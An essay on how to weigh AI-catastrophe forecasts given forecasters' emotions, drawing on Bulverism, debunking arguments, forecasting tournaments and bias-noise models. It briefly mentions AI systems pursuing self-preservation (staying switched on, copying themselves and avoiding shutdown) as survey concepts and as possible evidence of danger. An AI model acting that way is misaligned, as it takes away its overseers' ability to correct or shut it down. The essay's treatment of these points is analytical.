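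*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes a character called Eli, who hears a frightened podcast host and thinks, "another one of those anxious Luddites". The essay attributes Eli's reaction to motivated reasoning, so it answers one psychological explanation with another. Eli could respond with a third, and the exchange could continue indefinitely without either side discussing AI.

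Explanations of this sort are easy to produce. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributed the much wider spread of Coxon's post than of a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, partly to an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. Eighteen days later, in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) used the affect heuristic to explain why such warnings had caused so little alarm. If psychology can explain both a strong reaction and a weak one to the same news, the fact that an explanation fits is weak evidence that it is right. Neither writer uses his explanation to argue that the warnings are false. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and Wiggins sets aside whether the estimates are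 reasonable.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though daydreams are a poor source of chemical knowledge.

A common version of this mistake is Bulverism, which is assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. The writer C. S. Lewis named it in the 1940s after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis thought people should show that someone is wrong before explaining how the mistake came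 about.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, mostly disputes Coxon's argument. He also objects to attacks on Coxon's character, including an unsupported story that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus says that even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he has never seen this done well. Hamiel argues that Coxon's scenario depends on AI rapidly improving itself, for which he sees no evidence. These objections would be just as strong or weak if Coxon had been calm. Hamiel's remarks about films and bubbles don't strengthen them, although if the objections succeed, the remarks may help explain why so many people disagree.

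Lewis also imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic, not to study his psychology.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are harder to check than bank balances. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his figure. Even a forecaster who publishes all her arguments has to judge how much weight each deserves, and readers can't check that judgement by arithmetic. They have to decide how far to trust it, so its causes become relevant.

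### When the origin of a belief matters

The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, and he noticed that people who had studied there tended to accept a certain distinction about language, as he did, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too. This made him uneasy, because where a person studied isn't evidence about language. In philosophy, a debunking argument uses this kind of discovery about where a belief came from to undermine the belief.

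Roger White doubts that these arguments have much force of their own. On White's view, Cohen should be troubled that equally able people at Harvard disagree with him, which he could have known without thinking about his own education. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% should take seriously that informed colleagues put it at 1%, whatever mood any of them is in.

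Katia Vavova takes a middle position. She argues that learning about an irrelevant influence should lower a person's confidence only if it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't assume an answer to the question in dispute. A critic who says "you're just frightened of something that isn't going to happen" gives her no such reason, because whether it will happen is what they disagree about. He would give her one if he could show that people in her state usually overestimate risks of this kind on questions with known answers.

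The strongest case for paying attention to a forecaster's emotional state comes from work on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. David Christensen has argued that such evidence can require people to be less confident even in flawless reasoning. In the standard example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen often impairs people's reasoning without their feeling any different. She would be reckless to rely on her calculation, even though the altitude doesn't affect how much fuel she has and her arithmetic may be perfect. Rechecking it wouldn't help much, because lack of oxygen could impair that reasoning too.

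Suppose pilots get such calculations right 99% of the time normally and 60% of the time when short of oxygen, and the pilot has a 50% chance of being impaired. Her confidence in the answer should then fall from 99% to about 80%. She can make this adjustment because she has an altimeter and because researchers have measured what thin air does to people. Nobody has comparable error rates for frightened AI researchers, or for sceptics in denial. But just as the pilot can radio her figures to someone on the ground, a forecaster can ask people in a different state of mind to check the reasoning behind an estimate.

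Undermining an estimate doesn't support the opposite estimate. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 5% on his own but raises that to 12% because a researcher he respects says 40%. If he learns that her emotions would have led her to say 40% whatever the evidence, he should go back to 5%. He has no reason to go down to 1%, since her unreliability doesn't make AI safer. If he had never given her figure any weight, her emotions shouldn't change his estimate.

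### What an emotional explanation has to show

A critic who calls an emotion's effect on an estimate a bias needs to know that the effect leads away from the truth, but nobody can score estimates of extinction for accuracy. The critic can avoid this problem with a debunking argument, which requires showing four things, including that the emotion would have produced the estimate whether or not the danger was real.

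| What has to be true | High estimate, blamed on fear | Low estimate, blamed on denial |
|---|---|---|
| The state is present | She was frightened when she formed the estimate | He found the thought of catastrophe hard to bear |
| It affects judgements of this kind | Fear raises experts' estimates of unprecedented dangers | Dread leads experts to judge such dangers unlikely |
| It would have produced the estimate either way | She would still say 40% if safety tests had gone well | He would still say 1% if they had gone badly |
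| The stated reasons don't stand on their own | Calm people who study her reasons think they support a much lower figure | People with nothing to fear from the answer think his reasons support a much higher one |

Experiments on mood and wishful thinking give some support to the claim that emotional states affect judgements of risk, though mostly for students and online volunteers. Critics will usually find it harder to show that the estimate would have been the same if the evidence had been different. If a worrying safety test frightens a researcher, her fear depends on the evidence, even if it also makes her overreact. Depression that began before she had heard of AI is a better candidate for an influence that doesn't depend on the evidence, and so is the pain from infancy that Valentine suspects.

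The reasons for an estimate matter because emotions can lead people to good arguments as well as bad ones. If fear drives a researcher to search until she finds a real flaw in a safety method, her fear is no reason to dismiss the flaw. Often the reasons will support part of an estimate. If they justify 10% and she says 15%, her emotions can explain only the extra 5 percentage points.

People who judge whether the reasons for an estimate are sound may have feelings about the answer, whether they criticize the estimate or defend it. Studies that test other explanations can therefore help.

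### Knowledge as a rival explanation

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another was scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

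Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be in denial, but it is open to some of the same objections. Concern may cause the knowledge, by leading people to read about safety. Someone can also know what instrumental convergence means and think it is nonsense. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their concern to ignorance of how current systems work. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, but they knew the terms and mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation.

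The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, including a magazine article that didn't mention extinction and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, which Field chose partly for its emotional force. None of the texts clearly changed people's opinions. This is only weak evidence that frightening stories don't easily move experts, because just 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect.

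### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it read, forecast and argued. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

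| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
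| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. Participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the groups together, and one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found the groups differed more about the distant future and about how to reason. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

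The thousand-year question is the most useful for testing emotional explanations. At the end of the project, the groups differed by about 5.3 in log-odds on catastrophe by 2100, but by only about 0.4 on severe harm over a thousand years. If the concerned participants were just more pessimistic about AI, that should have raised both answers. Denial among the sceptics fits somewhat better, since a disaster centuries away is easier to accept. But people who believe the world changes slowly would give the same answers. Many of the sceptics also called their own forecasts worryingly high, which people trying not to think about a danger seldom do.

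Emotional effects also look too small to explain the gap. By the rough conversions in earlier sections, fear adds about 0.65 to the log-odds and wishful thinking subtracts about 0.5. Even if every concerned participant had been frightened and every sceptic had been thinking wishfully, the two effects together would explain only about a fifth of the gap.

Emotion may still have influenced the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report measuring anyone's mood, and they leave open whether factors other than evidence and argument helped form the participants' beliefs. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which could reflect sensible trust in informed colleagues or a wish to agree with friends. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so differences in personality may also have affected the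 estimates.

In an online discussion of the results, one superforecaster suggested that people in AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. This explains high estimates by pride and a sense of purpose rather than fear. He thought the superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds. Another commenter replied that the project had chosen them for their low estimates, so their failure to change their minds was weaker evidence than it looked. The superforecaster also argued, without appealing to psychology, that if a complicated argument fails to convince careful people who have spent many hours on it, it probably isn't as strong as its supporters think.

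Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change in beliefs, so the lack of movement isn't a sign that emotions about AI are unusually strong. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants named evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics said they would become more worried if METR (an independent evaluator) or a similar group found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The concerned group said they would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. If they meant it, emotion alone wasn't determining their estimates. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was close to the kind of evidence the sceptics had named, so asking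 the same 22 people again would show whether their estimates change as they predicted.

### Diagnosing strangers

Most public diagnoses involve no contact with the person. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, then running for president, was psychologically fit for the job, and 1,189 said he wasn't, without having examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. The American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical for its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure they haven't examined. People who diagnose AI researchers from posts on X usually have less training and less information than those psychiatrists had.

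An alarmed tone is weak evidence of a forecaster's emotional state, because calm people also write alarming posts when they think the news is alarming. Suppose a quarter of AI researchers are seriously distressed, and that 60% of the distressed researchers and 40% of the others would write in an alarmed tone about a worrying test result. A reader who sees such a post should raise the probability that its writer is distressed from 25% to only 33%. A sceptic's jokes are also weak evidence, since he may be avoiding the subject or may find it funny.

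Reporters can also get a person's feelings wrong after interviewing him. In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had been trying to describe a psychological challenge he was facing. He thinks this challenge may help explain why leading researchers with similar values disagree so strongly about the danger from AI.

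## How to adjust an estimate for the forecaster's emotional state

A reader who no longer dismisses frightened forecasters may still want to correct for their fear. Suppose a researcher he respects puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% and has said publicly that she is terrified. He doesn't want to discard her estimate, but he suspects her terror affected it. He needs an adjusted estimate and some idea of how far off it could be.

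### Six steps

1. Find out exactly which question she answered.
2. Judge those of her reasons that he is able to judge, and ask what figure they support on their own.
3. Write down what he actually knows about her emotional state.
4. Choose a direction for the shift and a range for its size.
5. Remove the shift in log-odds.
6. Do the same for people whose estimates are reassuringly low.

Wording comes first because it can matter more than everything else on the list. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. The answer format can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events,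 gave a median about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* wondered whether experts' estimates would also fall. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among people who had already thought about the question, but the survey hadn't tested them.

The reader can next go through the researcher's arguments. If he thinks they would lead a calm person to about 30%, the gap between that and her 50% is 0.85 in log-odds. Emotion can explain at most that gap, and it may explain none of it, because she may know things he doesn't. If he can't follow her arguments, he can't set this upper limit and should be less sure of any correction.

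In the third step, the analyst mostly crosses out evidence that doesn't show how the forecaster feels: an alarmed tone, a job in AI safety and the high estimate itself. Her own statement that she is terrified can stay. If the analyst only suspects distress, he can scale the correction by its probability. With a one in three chance that she is distressed, he would apply a third of the full correction.

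Fear tends to raise estimates of risk, but it is less clear which way other emotional states shift them. Anger or the wish to stop being afraid may lower them. Depression made predictions of unpleasant events less accurate but not consistently higher, so a forecaster's depression is a reason to trust an estimate less, but not to raise or lower it. When the direction of the shift is unclear, it is better to keep the estimate and widen the range around it.

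### A worked case

The size of the correction depends on how widely estimates vary and on how far the emotion moves a person compared with that variation. If estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, and fear moves a person by 0.3 standard deviations, the correction is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6:

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds − 0.6

An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, so subtracting 0.6 gives −0.6, or about 35%. An estimate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, which becomes −2.80, or about 6%. The table also shows the results for half and double the correction. The last row shows an upward correction to a low estimate from a forecaster who finds the subject unbearable.

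| Stated estimate | Correction of 0.3 | Correction of 0.6 | Correction of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from a frightened forecaster | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| 10%, from a frightened forecaster | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 3%, from a frightened forecaster | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.38%, from a forecaster in denial | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

A correction of 0.6 in log-odds changes the odds by a factor of 1.8, whether the original estimate is 50% or 0.38%. The procedure may still look harsher on pessimists, because the 50% estimate falls by 15 percentage points while the 0.38% estimate rises by only about 0.3.

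Both inputs are assumptions. The 0.3 is a rounded average from experiments that mostly frightened people briefly and then asked them about matters in which they had no expertise. The standard deviation of 2 roughly fits the AI Impacts survey but is much too small for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where roughly nine in ten answers about extinction from AI lay between one in a million and 37%. That range implies a standard deviation of about 4, which would double the correction to 1.2. But other forecasters' extreme answers presumably don't double the effect of fear on a researcher's estimate, so 2 is the more sensible figure.

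A reasonable downward correction to the frightened researcher's log-odds ranges from 0, if she is repeating a figure she settled on while calm, to about 1.4, the rough figure for anxiety disorders. Her 50% could therefore become anything from 50% down to 20%. If she has also seen tests that outsiders haven't, her fear is some evidence of danger. Giving that evidence a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would reverse 0.4 of the 0.6 correction, making the reader's estimate about 45%.

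The adjusted estimate is a guess at what the forecaster would have said when calm. The adjustment can't show whether that guess is closer to the truth than the original estimate.

### How much disagreement the correction removes

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The 169 participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. They could win money for persuading others and for predicting what others would say.

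For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. These figures are about 2.1 apart in log-odds, three and a half times the correction of 0.6 in the worked case. If we assume that the typical expert was frightened and subtract 0.6, 3% becomes 1.7%, still more than four times the superforecasters' figure. If we also assume that the typical superforecaster was in denial and add 0.6, 0.38% becomes 0.7%, and more than 40% of the log-odds gap remains.

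Changing the question shifted the superforecasters' median by almost as much as the gap between the groups. Their median was 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is 1.7 higher in log-odds than their figure for extinction, where AI kills nearly everyone.

There are some signs that temperament played a part. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Heninger had proposed much the same check for a gloomy temperament. But a shared culture alone could produce this pattern. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have discussed these risks together for years. One reader suggested giving participants personality tests. He expected the experts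 to be unusually open to strange ideas, because 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and he expected the most worried to score higher for neuroticism.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirming evidence more freely when no result is due that could embarrass them. If so, the bias comes from how people search for evidence, although fear could encourage that kind of search. General gloom would probably affect the short-range answers too, unless the data for those questions left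 too little room for mood to change them.

### Why track records can't yet show whom to discount

If frightened people had forecast badly on questions with known answers, a reader could discount their estimates without guessing how fear affected them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

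| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

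The institute also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their long-range risk estimates. The correlations were close to zero, so the better forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others. A reader therefore can't cite track records to discount either the pessimists or the optimists. More questions resolve in 2030, which may help, but even a clear result then would concern forecasts over eight years, not a century.

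The misses on AI progress might count against low estimates of risk in particular, because expecting slow progress is connected to expecting safety, though the two aren't the same. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The same people's earlier median for extinction from AI, without that assumption, was 0.225%, which is 1.5 lower in log-odds. By their own reasoning, superforecasters who have since become nearly certain that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070 should raise their estimates by more than twice the correction for fear.

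*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. Yet the median superforecaster that summer put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%, hardly more than the 2.13% of 2022. The samples differed, so these figures don't show whether individual forecasters changed their estimates. Superforecasters may also have found new reasons to expect that society will cope, and anyone who attributes the small change to denial would first have to rule that out.

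As a substitute for track records, the tournament scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the best five experts had a median of 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. That would favour the optimists if skill at predicting answers carried over to predicting events. But the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have talked to each other a lot.

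Readers also can't simply ask an AI system for an estimate. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions. Estimating the probability of extinction is very different from answering an ordinary forecasting question.

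### Bias, information and noise

So far the procedure has treated the effect of emotion as a bias, but a forecaster can be wrong in other ways. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the possibilities with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

Consistent errors and random variation can be illustrated with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25% every time. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her answers then vary with the outcome because she has information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. A third forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first.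 He also says 50% or 0%, and his answers average the correct 25%, but they vary independently of the outcome, which is noise.

A forecaster who is always frightened is like the one who has the wrong idea of the coin, while a forecaster whose fear comes and goes is like the one who is watching the wrong coin.

The general model imagines adding up everything that pushes an event towards happening or not happening. The event happens if the total, *Z*\*, is above zero. The forecaster relies on her own impression of that total, *Z*:

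bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Noise is the variation in the forecaster's impressions that does not covary with events.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to thousands of people's forecasts of world politics between 2011 and 2015. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Removing all the noise would have cut ordinary forecasters' error by roughly half, and removing the bias would have cut it by about a quarter. Perfect information would have removed the rest. A training course designed to correct biases improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

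They add that people find it easy to explain a bias by some flaw of character but hard to explain noise. In arguments about AI estimates, people often explain a figure of 50% by something about the person who gave it, when some of it may be random variation that would have been different a month later.

The study also shows that it is risky to assume a bias runs in the same direction on every subject. Most groups gave too much probability to departures from the status quo, but in the 2022 tournament both groups gave too little to the departures that AI progress brought. The general pattern is therefore a weak reason to lower an estimate of AI catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would be a departure from the status quo.

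The model needs many events with known outcomes. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult and perhaps impossible to separate bias from noise for a single event. A reader faces this problem when interpreting one researcher's 50% estimate of AI catastrophe.

A reader who adjusts an estimate for the forecaster's fear can also make it worse. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the model of bias, information and noise to AI forecasters trained with different scoring rules. Under two of the rules, the forecasters improved on bias and information but became noisier, which offset some of the gain. An untrained reader's guesses about who is frightened could add noise in the same way. Taking 0.6 off the estimate of someone who wasn't frightened adds as much error as the same correction removes for someone who was. A reader who corrects 20 estimates when fewer than ten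 of the forecasters were frightened would do better to correct none.

### Stacked corrections

In mid-2025 a writer on an online forum published a correction to his own estimate of the probability of AI doom. He had split the question into 11 claims, given each a probability and multiplied them to get 37.5%. This seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried. Together these factors come to 0.09, which lowered his estimate to 3.38%.

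None of the factors corrected for emotion, but they show what can go wrong with any list of corrections. He called them Bayes factors, or likelihood ratios, which multiply the odds rather than the probability. Multiplying his odds of 0.6 by the same factors gives 5.1%.

The adjustments also overlap. Superforecasters know that earlier prophecies failed and that AI companies are still developing AI, and both facts have presumably helped keep their estimates low. Someone who has adjusted for superforecasters' views has therefore already adjusted for much of the rest. If the forecaster had multiplied his odds by only the factor of 0.2, he would have arrived at about 11%. Even that factor had a weak basis, because it relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between 22 people, half of whom were sceptical from the start.

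All three factors pointed the same way. Before he began, the forecaster had thought the answer was between 1 and 5%, and his final estimate was in that range. He acknowledged that this ought to make readers suspicious. One commenter guessed that he might have picked different factors if the first part of the analysis had come out differently.

In 2026 he revised his estimate to 17.42% and said that his earlier way of correcting had been completely wrong. His uncorrected figure had risen only from 37.5 to 42.22%. With the old factors that would have taken him from 3.4 to 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from changing the corrections. He dropped the factors for failed prophecies and for insiders, and replaced the third with a weighted average of his own figure and the superforecasters' 0.88%:

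0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new method is less one-sided, but its result depends heavily on the scale used. Applying the same weights in log-odds would give 4.9%. He said that he could have adjusted logarithmically and that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. The superforecasters' figure was for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite what he was estimating.

He also changed how he treated insiders. In 2025 he counted their apparent calm as evidence of safety. By 2026 many of them were expressing alarm. By the same logic, he should have counted this as evidence of danger and applied a factor above 1, but he decided that insiders were a poor guide. That may be right, but if a forecaster counts insiders only when they are reassuring, his estimates will drift downward whatever insiders say.

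A critic who corrects for each emotional influence separately can easily overcorrect. He might say that a frightened researcher is anxious, has anxious friends, grew up on films about killer robots, enjoys feeling important and likes the attention. If he subtracts 0.6 from the natural log-odds of her estimate for each of these, the total of 3.0 lowers it from 50% to 5%. Her defender could list five pressures towards complacency, add 0.6 for each, and raise it to 95%. Most of the critic's items aren't separate, since her friends and the films may have made her anxious. It is safer to make one correction for all emotional influences together and to decide its size before calculating the result.

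### What forecasters can do themselves

The researcher is in a better position to adjust her estimate than her readers are, because she has some idea of how she feels and can answer the question again.

A forecaster could answer the same question on ten days spread over a few months, without looking at her earlier figures, and average the results. If passing moods shift her estimate by about 0.5 in log-odds from day to day, averaging ten independent answers reduces this to about 0.16.

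Averaging has the best evidence of any of these methods, though the evidence comes from combining different people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the tournament was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averages help almost entirely by reducing noise. A forecaster who averages her own estimates from different days should expect a smaller gain, because they share far more of their errors than different people's estimates do and she may remember her previous answer.

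She should also average her estimates in log-odds. Satopää and colleagues point out that noise pulls an average of raw probabilities towards 50%, because a figure near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. If she says 1%, 2% and 15% on three days, the plain average is 6%, mostly because of one bad day. The average in log-odds is about 3%.

Before each answer, a forecaster could rate her mood from 0 to 10 and note what she had read about AI that day. If her estimates average 12% on bad days and 9% on good ones, the difference is about 0.3 in log-odds. Her notes would help her tell whether her mood had shifted her estimates or alarming news had affected both. No published study appears to have followed AI forecasters this way, so the only reason to keep such a record is that it might reveal a pattern she would otherwise miss. It can't show whether her estimates are more accurate on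 good days or bad ones, or reveal the effect of a low mood that never lifts.

The forecaster can also take another minute to write down where her mood came from. If Schwarz and Clore are right, a bad mood will stop influencing her estimate once she traces it to a sleepless night, but the evidence for this is too weak to rely on. If the mood came from a report about a misbehaving model, naming the source may still help by reminding her that she has already counted that report as evidence.

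Breaking the question into parts lets colleagues see which step they disagree with. It is much less certain that this makes an estimate of AI catastrophe more accurate, and it doesn't keep feelings out. The forum writer admitted basing some of the probabilities for his 11 claims on "vibes". The forecaster can at least stop one mood from compounding across all the parts by answering them on different days. In the earlier example of five steps, this would cut the typical shift in the total from about 0.7 to about 0.3, provided her moods on those days were unrelated. She could also estimate the answer to the whole question separately and look for the reason if the two figures are far apart.

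These adjustments will not remove a bias that the forecaster has every day. Of the methods that Satopää and colleagues tested on forecasts of world politics, only working in teams clearly reduced bias. The organisers had warned those teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. The teams in the 2022 tournament argued about AI for months and hardly changed their estimates. Teamwork may have helped more in world politics because those forecasters soon found out who had been right.
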